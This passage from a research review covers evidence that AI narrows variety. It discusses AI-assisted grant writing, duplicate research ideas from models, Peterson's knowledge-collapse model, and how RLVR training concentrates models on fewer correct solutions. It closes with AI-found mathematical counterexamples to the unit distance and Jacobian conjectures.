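Qian and colleagues measured how distinctive each abstract was by its average embedding distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before. They then ranked the abstracts within each year, from 0 for the most typical to 100 for the most unusual.

Averaging over thousands of grants amounts to comparing an abstract with their centre. If x is the abstract's embedding and m is the average of the funded abstracts' embeddings, all first scaled to length 1, then

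average distance = 1 − x · m

The study is therefore one of the few direct tests of whether AI makes work more average in the ordinary sense. It does not test for copying, because a proposal that closely imitated one very unusual grant would still count as distinctive.

The researchers then fitted this model:

distinctiveness = β × α + δ × log(funding) + year + field + investigator

The last term accounts for each investigator's usual level of distinctiveness, so β reflects how the distinctiveness of an investigator's own proposals varies with how much of them AI wrote. Without this term, the result might show only that investigators with more conventional ideas use AI more.

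Proposals and awards with more AI text were less distinctive at both NSF and NIH. Awards at the 75th percentile of AI text (α) ranked lower in distinctiveness than those at the 25th, by about 5 percentile points at NSF and 4 at NIH.

Proposals with more AI text were modestly more typical than others from the same year. This does not show that grants as a whole have become more alike, because ranks within a year always average about 50, even if every proposal moves towards the centre at once.

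The result also depends somewhat on the detector. When Qian and colleagues used Google's Gemini instead of GPT-3.5 to produce the example AI text, the association with distinctiveness was no longer significant. They point out that most applicants in 2023 would have used ChatGPT, so words typical of Gemini are a less reliable sign that an applicant used AI. This explanation is reasonable but would be more convincing if a detector built on a different model from the period gave an equally strong result.

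### Similar wording or similar ideas

A language model might make different ideas look alike by describing them in the same way. To test this, Qian and colleagues compared the 2021 abstracts with GPT-3.5's rewrites of them. If typical AI wording alone made abstracts look conventional, the rewrites should have been closer to the previous year's grants than the originals were. On average, they were almost exactly as far away.

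This seems to conflict with the finding by Abdulhai and colleagues that models' revisions moved student essays far in a shared direction. The difference may arise because Qian and colleagues used an embedding model trained on scientific papers and the citations between them, which probably responds more to subject and less to style. Grant abstracts are also formal to begin with.

The test makes it unlikely that wording alone explains the result, but it has two gaps. First, an average can stay the same while unusual abstracts become more typical and typical ones become more unusual. Second, GPT-3.5 started from finished abstracts, which already contained the aims and methods. If a scientist gives a model rough notes instead, the model has to fill in some of these, which is where it could most easily make a proposal's content more conventional.

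Even if the ideas really are more typical, AI may not be the reason. A scientist might write a risky proposal with great care and let a chatbot draft a routine one. Comparing proposals by the same scientist doesn't rule this out, because one person can have both kinds of project. Qian and colleagues say that their results are correlations.

Proposals with more AI text differed no more from the same investigator's earlier proposals than those with less. This counts against the hope that language models would help scientists move into unfamiliar fields by explaining the background.

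### Funding and later papers

The same increase in AI text was associated with a funding chance about 4 percentage points higher at NIH, but had no significant association with funding at NSF.

Qian and colleagues suggest that NIH reviewers may care more about whether a project is feasible and follows an established pattern, but they call this speculative. The difference between the agencies may also be smaller than it appears. The NSF sample was less than half the size of the NIH one, so a real effect would have been harder to detect there, and a significant result at only one agency does not prove that the two differ.

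NIH awards with more AI text led to about 5% more papers in their first year or two, but not to significantly more papers among the 5% most cited in their field. At NSF, there was no significant association between AI text and publications.

If AI does raise the chance of NIH funding, scientists have a reason to use it even if it narrows the range of projects. In July 2025 the agency tried to limit this use by announcing that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicants' original work.

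### Duplicate research ideas

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) is the best-known early test of what happens when scientists ask a model what to study. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet propose 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics in language-model research, such as reducing bias or factual errors. They counted an idea as a duplicate if its embedding similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were not duplicates, even though the prompt listed the titles of previous ideas and told the model to avoid repeating them. New ideas became rarer as the model generated more, and the number of distinct ideas levelled off.

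Experts still rated the best of these AI ideas as more novel than human ones. The study recruited 49 researchers to write one proposal each and 79 to review proposals without knowing where they came from. On a ten-point scale, reviewers gave the AI ideas 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The human writers may not have done their best work, though, since on average they placed their proposals only in the top 43% of their past ideas.

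The count of 200 can't be compared with a human figure, because nobody collected 4,000 ideas from people. All the ideas on a topic also followed the same template, which would have made them more similar. Even so, asking for more ideas soon stopped producing new ones.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, so the more recent test by Bisht and colleagues is a better guide to current models. They gave 12 models from four companies the full text of 102 papers in materials science and biology and asked for new hypotheses that would extend each paper. Every model answered ten times per paper. The table shows the average embedding similarity and the effective number of different hypotheses among ten, also computed from embeddings.

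| | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity within one model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Similarity between companies | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Effective number, ten answers from one model | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Effective number, one answer from each of ten models | 3.6 | 3.1 |

Asking ten models instead of one increased the variety by only about a fifth to a quarter, so a laboratory that consults several models in the hope of independent suggestions would gain little. As in the hivemind study, there were no human answers for comparison, so we can't tell how low 3.6 is. Bisht and colleagues blame preference training, but they did not test this by comparing models before and after that stage.

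How varied a model's ideas are also depends on the request. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) used Claude Haiku to suggest one future project to each of 24 scientists in three areas of AI. Four of the 24 suggestions fell into groups of repeated ideas. That is a lot for such a small community, but the other 20 did not, probably because the model tailored each suggestion to the person. The suggestions fitted their recipients much better than they fitted the other scientists. Scientists who tell a model about their own work may therefore get more varied ideas than the 4,000 repetitive ones would lead us to expect.

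AI-generated research ideas can also repeat what people have already thought of. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) cites Gupta and Pruthi's finding that such ideas often restate earlier work without crediting it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers gave AI agents the questions behind two research projects. The people who had done those projects said that the agents' hypotheses resembled their own first approaches. Starting where an expert would is not a fault, but in trial runs the agents had also tended to settle on an approach before exploring enough alternatives.

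### How Peterson's model of knowledge collapse works

None of this shows that a narrower search is harmful. Hao and colleagues found that a sub-field's breadth had almost no correlation with its citations or with how disruptive its papers were, meaning the extent to which later work cites them instead of earlier work. Concentrating on a few questions can even help, because more people check and extend the same results.

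The best-known argument for harm comes from *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024), which simulates what happens when AI makes common knowledge easier to obtain than rare knowledge.

The model represents the truth as a bell-shaped distribution. The middle stands for well-known ideas and the tails for rare ones. Peterson calls this a metaphor and does not claim that truth really has this shape. In each round, 25 people choose among three options:

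- They can pay full price for a sample from the whole distribution, like someone who spends weeks in an archive.
- They can pay less for a sample from AI, which never comes from the tails. In the standard version, AI leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the centre, which is over two-fifths of the distribution.
- They can do nothing.

What the public believes is a smoothed curve through the latest 100 samples. Peterson measures how far this curve, q, is from the truth, p, with the Hellinger distance:

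H = √( ½ ∫ (√p − √q)² dx )

The distance is 0 if the two curves are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. A person's reward depends on how much their sample reduces this distance. If it falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the reward is 0.1 times a number that varies from person to person.

This gives people a reason to resist the narrowing, because when few people sample the tails, a sample from there moves public belief further towards the truth and earns more. People don't know in advance what a sample will be worth, so they estimate it from the rewards in earlier rounds. A setting called the learning rate controls how quickly they update their estimates.

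The narrowing accumulates because of the last step, in which a new generation arrives every ten rounds and takes current public belief to be the whole range of what there is to know. After that, even people who don't use AI sample from this narrower range, and those who do use AI sample from it with the tails cut off.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly the spread can shrink. Suppose that half of all samples come from AI and that each generation starts with a normal curve. AI samples have about 17% of the variance of samples from the full curve, so the mixture has about 59%, and the width of the curve (its standard deviation) falls to 77% of the original. Each later generation narrows the curve by the same proportion, so after three generations the width is 45% of the original.

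The decline is slower in Peterson's simulation because people can respond. The table gives the distances from the true curve after nine generations. To make each distance easier to picture, the last column gives the width, relative to the true curve, of a normal curve that is the same distance away and differs only in width.

| Price of AI samples | Distance from the truth | Equivalent width |
|---|---|---|
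| Same as full samples | 0.09 | 83% |
| 20% cheaper | 0.22 | 64% |
| 50% cheaper | 0.40 | 41% |

The outcome depends on the settings. When people learn quickly that rare knowledge is valuable, they keep more of it. When AI leaves out only what lies more than two standard deviations from the centre, it does little damage. Without new generations, public belief loses some of its tails and then stabilises, so the collapse happens only when people mistake the knowledge they inherited for all there is. Peterson adds that a generation can also be a round of AI processing, so several can pass in an afternoon when a reader asks AI to summarise an AI-written article that drew on AI-edited web pages.

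### Whether the assumptions hold

In the model, AI never supplies rare knowledge, which is too strong an assumption. Training a language model to predict text does not stop it from producing rare content, although later training and sampling settings can make such content less common. However, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) find in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* that leading language models often give only a few standard answers when many are valid.

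Language models' answers may be becoming more varied. *What and Whose Knowledge?* examined 70 million claims that 27 models made about 155 topics. The variety of claims rose over three years in every model family except Alibaba's Qwen. Yet every model still offered less variety than the top web pages from a Google search, and larger models offered less than smaller ones. Letting models consult web pages before answering increased the variety.

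Peterson also assumes that AI makes only common knowledge easier to obtain. A language model that translates an obscure paper or explains an unfamiliar method makes rare knowledge easier to obtain too, and if that effect were large enough, the result could reverse. There is no sign of this so far in the grant records, where scientists who used more AI did not move further from their earlier work.

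A deeper objection is that the model counts any loss of rare ideas as harm, because its society does best when its beliefs match a fixed distribution. In science, many rare ideas are rare because they are wrong, and a field that drops them has learned something. The people in the model cannot learn this way, because they give every sample equal weight and never test one. A fixed distribution is a more natural assumption for a question such as what makes a good life, which may have many valuable answers.

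*RAG Collapse* (2026), a study of what happens when models retrieve their own writing, notes that people produce a similar narrowing without AI when they all rely on the same sources or on Google's first results. AI makes it much easier to fill the web with variations on one answer. If people write up that answer themselves, software that detects AI text will not flag it.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* reaches a similar conclusion using an economic model in which people who work out a problem for themselves also add a little to what everyone knows. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who contributes to medical understanding by working through a difficult diagnosis. If AI supplies the diagnosis, the patient may be better off, but the doctor no longer makes that contribution. According to a summary from MIT, moderately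 accurate AI can be a net benefit in this model, but very accurate AI can do harm because people stop making the effort that general knowledge depends on. Below a certain threshold, knowledge and the incentive to learn decline together.

More varied answers from AI would not prevent this collapse. But *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* stresses that it is unlikely where professional norms, curiosity or institutions keep people working things out for themselves. Science has all of these, though its rewards for fast publication work against them.

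What people do when a copied answer fails also matters. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and others of Rogers' paradox, in which easy copying leaves a population no better off because copiers do not keep up with a changing world. Adding an AI system to copy from did not remove the paradox, but letting people reject the AI's answer after it failed and learn for themselves did. Scientists do this whenever they run an experiment and abandon a hypothesis that does not fit the results. Bisht and colleagues warn that asking another AI system is a poor substitute because it will probably suggest much the same hypothesis.

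## What rewards for checkable answers do to the variety of solutions

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by reinforcing only the answers that pass an automatic check. In experiments, this often makes the model's correct answers more alike, even though the check treats them all equally. The effect appears mostly on the tasks the model is rewarded for.

### The training loop

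RLVR typically uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or one of its variants. The model writes a group of answers to one question, for example 16. A program called a verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. GRPO turns each reward into a weight by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of the 16 answers pass, each correct answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes answers with positive weights more probable and the others less probable, and the updated model moves on to the next question.

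When all 16 answers pass, or all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

### Why the more common correct answer gains ground

Suppose that a question has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong one. The model gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, so its average reward is 0.5. It computes these probabilities from raw numbers called logits, and an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. A training step that follows the gradient of the average reward, which is the direction of fastest improvement, changes each logit by

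step size × probability × (reward − average reward)

With a step size of 1, A's logit rises by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, B's rises by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and the wrong answer's falls by 0.25. The model's chance of being right rises from 50% to 59%. But the odds of A against B also rise, from 1.5 to 1.5 × exp(0.15 − 0.10) = 1.58, so A's share of the correct answers rises from 60% to 61.2%.

When two solutions earn the same reward, training increases the probability of one more than the other if the model already produces it more often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) describes this as a feedback loop, since each training step widens the gap between the two solutions and makes the next increase more unequal.

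The push is also proportional to how often the model is wrong, so the drift slows as the model improves and would stop if it never made a mistake. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that any mixture of correct answers then earns the maximum reward, whether the model divides its answers evenly between A and B or always gives A. The mixture it ends up with depends on how far A has pulled ahead by then. If training continues in very small steps, the example develops like this:

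| Chance of a correct answer | A's share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 99% | 83% |
| 99.9% | 93% |

Much of the loss comes late, when there is hardly any accuracy left to gain.

The size of the change in this example isn't realistic, because real models build answers token by token and use the same parameters for all of them. The direction of the change also depends on an assumption. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) treats GRPO as neutral between correct answers on average. In that kind of mathematical model, equal rewards multiply the probabilities of A and B by the same factor, so A's share would stay at 60%.

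### What random sampling adds

Even if training were neutral on average, chance would still change the proportions of different solutions, because the model learns from a limited number of attempts. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares this to genetic drift, in which a gene variant spreads or dies out by luck. These random changes shrink with the square root of the number of attempts in a group, so a group four times as large halves them.

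The fluctuations do not cancel out over time, because a lost answer rarely comes back. A correct answer with a 1% probability has a 15% chance of appearing in a group of 16 samples. At 0.1%, the chance is under 2%. An answer that does not appear gets no reinforcement, and the correct answers that do appear gain probability at its expense. In a simulation by Lochab and colleagues, the correct answers started with equal probabilities, and GRPO still converged on an arbitrary one.

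In preference training, a penalty for moving away from a reference model should preserve the relative odds of equally rewarded answers. The developers of Olmo 3 left this penalty out of their RLVR stage, as Karouzos and colleagues note. Even with the penalty, training may not preserve these odds. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) analyses training with the penalty when sampling has found only some of the correct answers. Answers that were already common are more likely to be sampled and rewarded, so their odds rise relative to correct answers that the model never tried.

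### Counting different solutions

To measure this effect in real models, researchers need to know when two correct answers are really different. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) uses problems whose verifier identifies which solution an answer gives as well as checking that it is correct, so it doesn't need embeddings or AI judges to compare answers. Its benchmark, ModeBench, has five kinds of problem. The last column gives the average number of known solutions at the easiest of the five difficulty levels.

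| Problem | What makes two solutions different | Known solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Graph: colour the points of a network so that linked points never match | The colours | 6.3 |
| Countdown: combine given numbers to reach a target | The calculation, ignoring the order of sums and products | 4.5 |
| Python: write a one-line function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | The divisors returned | 229 |
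| MathIR: solve an equation by choosing steps from a menu | The equations along the way | 5.0 |
| PantryPlan: choose ingredients for a snack within nutritional limits | The set of ingredients | 18.2 |

The main measure is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions. It uses the same sum of squares as the effective number of answers, but counts only correct answers, so a model cannot raise its score just by answering correctly more often.

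The researchers trained small models for eight passes over 384 problems of one kind, then tested them on 128 new ones. For Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, variety fell in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered three training methods and five kinds of problem. Before training, the model solved 73 of the 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, it did so for as few as 22.

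Smaller models lost more variety. After training with GRPO or Dr. GRPO, the average chance that two correct answers differed fell by about 99% in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and by 51% to 65% in models with 1 billion and 3 billion.

### Frontier models on the same problems

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven leading commercial models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, gave eight answers to each of 128 harder graph problems, and all 1,024 were correct. On average, each set of eight contained only 1.16 different colourings. Two correct answers to the same problem matched 95.1% of the time, compared with about 19% if the model had spread its answers evenly over the known solutions.

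Asking many more times added little variety. With 512 answers per problem, GPT-5.6 Sol found an average of 1.72 colourings on the graph problems. On Python problems of the same difficulty, it found 1.34 solutions out of about 355. The results on PantryPlan were less extreme, with five to seven sets of ingredients found out of 16 or 17.

Across the seven models, the effective number of solutions ranged from 1.17 for Claude Opus 5 to 1.47 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These results do not show that RLVR caused the low variety, because the companies do not publish model versions from before and after that stage. The prompts also asked for one answer, so a model could comply by giving the same valid colouring every time.

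Prompt wording also affected variety. When the researchers removed guidance on the order of operations from some of the algebra prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost one more distinct solution per eight correct answers. Raising the temperature was a less reliable way to increase variety. With GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning turned off, an increase from 0 to 2 raised the number of different correct solutions per eight answers from 0.67 to 1.15, but accuracy fell from 62% to 56%. For Kimi K3, an increase from 1 to 1.5 cut accuracy from 97% to 21%, mostly because the answers ran until they hit the length limit.

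Taking four answers from each of two models yielded only 0.12 to 0.27 more solutions on average than taking eight from one. The second model helped in this case because the two had settled on partly different solutions.

### Practising every solution that turns up

D'Aliberti and colleagues propose a remedy, called Re:Max, that stops a model from forgetting solutions. When the model finds a new solution to a training problem, the software stores one example of it, up to 16 per problem. At each later step, the model does its usual RLVR update and also practises imitating the stored solutions to one problem, all with equal weight regardless of how often each one came up.

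Re:Max takes its usual update from MaxRL, which gives correct answers more weight when they are rare in the group. The table shows how many percentage points replay added to MaxRL at the easiest level, averaged over the five kinds of problem.

| Model | At least one of eight answers is correct | Two correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | +31 | +30 |
| Falcon3, 1 billion | +13 | +5 |
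| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | +15 | +9 |

Accuracy and variety rose together, which is encouraging because many other remedies increase one but reduce the other. The extra variety also helped on some tasks when the problem changed. The researchers took four correct answers, then removed an option from the problem, such as an ingredient. With Re:Max, the chance that at least one of the four still worked was 11 percentage points higher for graphs and 7 points higher for PantryPlan, but it hardly changed for Countdown or MathIR.

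Some of the gain in the smallest model comes from rescuing training that had gone wrong. In the Python runs with Dr. GRPO alone, only 1.5% of the groups contained both right and wrong answers, so the model learned nothing from nearly all the rest. It ended up repeating a single response to each problem. Adding replay to Dr. GRPO with only one stored solution per problem still produced 58% of the improvement in variety. Much of the benefit therefore comes from keeping any past correct solution, and less from balancing several.

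The largest model in the main benchmark experiments had 7 billion parameters, and the researchers ran each method on it only once per kind of problem. For graphs, replay raised from 6% to 35% the chance that two correct answers were different, but for PantryPlan it lowered that chance slightly. In MathIR, the model trained without replay lost the skill and got none of 4,096 answers right. With replay, it kept the skill but nearly always used the same solution. Nobody has shown that the method would work on a frontier model.

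Replay also preserves only solutions the model finds, and it needs a verifier that can distinguish between them. On four ordinary maths tests, where the verifier checks only the final answer, Re:Max did no better overall than MaxRL. An older remedy, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, beat replay on PantryPlan when each was added to Dr. GRPO. The starting model already produced varied solutions there, so staying close to it helped.

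Other remedies change the reward. Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by how often that answer appears in the group, Lochab and colleagues shift weight towards under-represented correct answers, and Gai and colleagues give a bonus to correct answers that were unlikely under the base model. *UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts a strategy number in the prompt and rewards the model for answering differently under each number. This raised multi-attempt scores on school maths by about 3% for two models and lowered them for a third.

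On ModeBench, GAPO was the strongest alternative to replay. It gives more weight to rarer solutions in the group. Two correct answers were more likely to differ under GAPO than under Dr. GRPO, by 22.5 points on average. The average gain for Re:Max was 32 points, but GAPO did better on PantryPlan. The researchers did not tune the alternative methods for the benchmark, so the ranking is provisional.

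### Why Olmo 3 kept most of its variety

In the Olmo 3 study, by contrast, models kept 93% of the base model's variety after reinforcement learning alone. Differences in the two studies' tasks and measures explain most of the apparent conflict between that result and these losses.

The Olmo figure averages 15 sets of tasks, most of which had little to do with what a given model was rewarded for, whereas ModeBench tests models on the kind of problem they trained on. The Olmo models lost more variety on tasks close to what they were rewarded for. The first model rewarded for code kept 90% of its variety on code tasks, while the model given general rewards kept all of it. The Instruct model lost 5 points on average in its reinforcement stage, but 37 on school maths.

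The Olmo figure also measures embedding distance among all answers, right and wrong. Two different colourings of a graph, written as "131" and "212", might have very similar embeddings, although ModeBench counts them as separate solutions. Two wordings of the same proof might have very different embeddings, although they are the same solution. But the choice of measure may not fully explain the difference in results. Karouzos and colleagues also compared the structure of correct programs, and those from the models trained by reinforcement alone were still diverse.

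Training length is harder to compare because each of the main Olmo models drew on about 105,000 prompts, while the ModeBench models trained repeatedly on a few hundred problems. That repetition probably made them more likely to produce only one kind of answer. Longer training does not always reduce variety. The Olmo code model with longer training kept more overall variety than the one with shorter training. In ModeBench, the smallest model was already so repetitive after eight passes that four more made almost no difference.

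The amount of learning also matters, since most of the Olmo models trained by reinforcement learning alone had changed little. RLVR seems to reduce variety where it substantially changes how a model solves a problem, and to have little effect on variety in tasks unlike those it was trained on.

### Does RLVR only sharpen what the base model can do?

The loss of variety is part of a larger dispute about whether RLVR teaches a model anything new. The usual evidence is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt,

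pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each 5% of the time. After RLVR, the model solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 45% on average, compared with 5% for the base model. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still can't score above 50%.

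Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared several families of open models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. They concluded that current RLVR makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce, but often reduces the number of problems it can solve overall. Training on a stronger model's answers could add new abilities.

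One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts can be right by luck. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On AIME, they found that the base model's reasoning was sound for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model's for four of six. These results are reassuring, but the sample is very small. They also found the crossover in programming, where a guess is unlikely to pass every test.

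A more basic difficulty is defining when a base model is "able" to solve a problem. Language models give some probability to every possible text, so with unlimited attempts they would eventually produce any solution. Yue and colleagues accept this and rely on practical numbers of attempts. But if a base model finds a proof once in a million attempts, 256 attempts will find it only about 0.03% of the time. A training method that made the model find that proof routinely would give users a new ability, whether or not it counts as sharpening.

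In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the sharpening explanation more directly. RLVR raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. If training only made the base model's most likely answers more likely, sampling from a sharpened version of the base model should have a similar effect. They sharpened it by raising its probabilities for whole answers to the fourth power. Sharpening helped on easier problems, but on AIME it was no better overall than always taking the most likely next token.

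They then let the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's choice whenever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This happened at only 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% alone. RLVR had changed relatively few token choices, but those changes affected the text that followed and nearly doubled the length of the answers.

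The trained model also became more repetitive in form, using an average of 3.2 different openings across 16 answers, compared with 15.6 for the base model. Combining the two models preserved more variety and solved 67.5% of the problems with 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone, though each attempt took more computation because both models had to run for every token. Much of the accuracy that RLVR adds therefore does not depend on the loss of variety that comes with it.

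Ordinary RLVR learns nothing from problems that the model never solves, because every attempt gets a reward of 0, yet these are the problems that call for something new. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can take a model past this limit. It tests whether the trained model solves problems that the base model could not solve with the same large number of attempts. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses when a model can learn to combine steps if only the final answer earns a reward. Training can pick out a correct step only if that step makes a correct final answer sufficiently more likely. With a poor base model it may not, and RLVR can then fail on even very simple combinations.

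The narrowing depends on the training method. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, d'Aliberti and colleagues found that the chance of getting at least one correct answer in 32 attempts fell from 87.5% to 76.7% after training with Dr. GRPO, but only to 85.0% with MaxRL. On two of their five other maths tests, Dr. GRPO raised that chance slightly.

Yue and colleagues were right that ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can make it more likely that all of a model's attempts at a problem fail. Their stronger conclusion, that the base model limits what the trained model can solve, covers particular methods applied to open models of up to 32 billion parameters. They expected better methods to exceed that limit.

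### What a unit test does not check

Unit tests check only what a program does, so even a verifier that recognised every correct solution would ignore most of how the code is written. Suppose two functions both return the correct average of a list. One is two clear lines. The other has variables called "tmp1" and "tmp2", repeats the same loop and checks three times that the list is not empty. Both get a reward of 1. ModeBench would not distinguish them either, because its Python verifier treats programs that return the same numbers as the same solution.

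Names, structure and needless checks can therefore drift in the same way as answers A and B. If most of the passing programs share a habit, training may spread it even though it did nothing to make them pass. A needless check may even slightly raise a program's chance of passing, because it can prevent a crash on an unusual test and rarely causes one. This could help explain why code on Kaggle became more alike in form, but none of these experiments tested that explanation. Fine-tuning and preference training also shape a model's coding style.

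A stricter check could be whether the maintainer of a software project would accept a change into the code. A maintainer can reject working code because it is hard to read or does not suit the rest of the project.

The score measures whether code is acceptable but not how varied it is, so a model could pass by writing every change in one tidy style that most maintainers tolerate. If developers used such judgements as rewards, they would also bring back the main problem of preference training, in which small differences in the judge's taste become large differences in what the model writes. The effect on variety would depend on whose judgement they used. Rewarding one general idea of good code would push all projects towards it, while rewarding each project's own conventions would teach the model to write differently for each one.

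## Mathematical discoveries and invention tests for models trained by reinforcement

A model that keeps returning the same colouring of a graph, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, may still solve a problem that nobody else has solved, because a discovery takes only one good answer. In 2026 language models settled several famous mathematical questions. Two of the results are hard to reconcile with some critics' claim that models are not just repetitive but can only produce what is typical of the human text they were trained on.

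### Points exactly one unit apart

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A grid with a better spacing gives more, and the number then grows as

n^(1 + C/log log n)

where C is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that this would happen with every arrangement, so that none could do much better than the grid. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ stays fixed above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014.

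The improved grid works because of numbers such as (3 + 4i)/5, where i is the square root of −1. This number is exactly one unit from zero, since 3² + 4² = 5², so adding it to any point gives another point one unit away. In a grid with a spacing of 1/5, each point away from the edge has 12 others exactly one unit away, compared with four in the ordinary grid. With a spacing of 1/65, each has 36.

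The model replaced these numbers with larger number systems from algebraic number theory, which can also be plotted in the plane. Within any one system, the number of partners still grows too slowly to disprove the conjecture. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Alon, Bloom and colleagues explain that a new idea was to use an infinite sequence of ever larger systems. The number of partners and the number of points then both grow exponentially with the size of the system, so the number of partners is at least a fixed power of the number of points, as the result requires.

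Alon and colleagues write that perhaps most experts believed the conjecture, so a model that could only repeat the prevailing view would have tried to prove it. In its reasoning, the model instead considered that the enormous size of such systems might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples".

Number theorists already knew how to build the sequence, and others had used such sequences to pack spheres and design codes. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the companion paper, credited current models with "original ingenious ideas". Both can be right, because an original idea in mathematics is often an unlikely combination of known ones.

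The result also gave people new directions to explore. Later in May, *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (Bloom, Sawin and colleagues, 2026) cited the work while addressing another well-known conjecture. *Split primes and the Elekes-Rónyai problem* (2026) followed in June.

### The Jacobian counterexample

The second result concerns maps that take a point (x, y, z) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches volumes near each point. If it is never zero, the map sends points that are close together to different places. According to the Jacobian conjecture, a polynomial map with this property on points with complex coordinates never sends two points to the same place, however far apart they are.

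On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the company's model Claude Fable. Its three coordinates are:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. For example, the last coordinate of the second point's image is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also verified the map by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

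The counterexample was much harder to find than to check. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao notes that the determinant of a map of this degree could have more than 1,300 coefficients besides the constant, all of which must be zero. (Tao's post gives 1,299, but the formula beside it gives 1,329.) The map has three polynomials, and a polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao concludes that a brute-force search was very unlikely to succeed.

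Mathematicians soon found a simpler way to understand the example. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. Any root of the cubic can belong to the linear factor, so a cubic with three different roots can come from three pairs of factors. This means that three inputs give the same output. But a small change to the factors moves the roots only slightly. As long as the linear factor's root is separate from the other two, it remains clear which root it is, so no two nearby pairs give the same cubic. The pairs have five coefficients, though, while the conjecture is about maps with three free coordinates. Tao shows that two well-chosen conditions on the coefficients leave exactly three free coordinates, but has no fully satisfying geometric explanation of why this works.

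### What developers have said about training

These discoveries are not evidence that RLVR makes models inventive. OpenAI says only that its model is a new general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. Alon and colleagues add that it produced the proof "in one shot" and that people then used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to improve the presentation. Ramos and colleagues report that Akhil Mathew prompted the question that led to the Jacobian map, but they do not say how Anthropic trained Fable.

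Training on a wide range of text, reinforcement learning, long reasoning and a well-chosen question could all have contributed. To separate their effects, researchers would have to give versions of one model from before and after RLVR the same problems and the same number of attempts.

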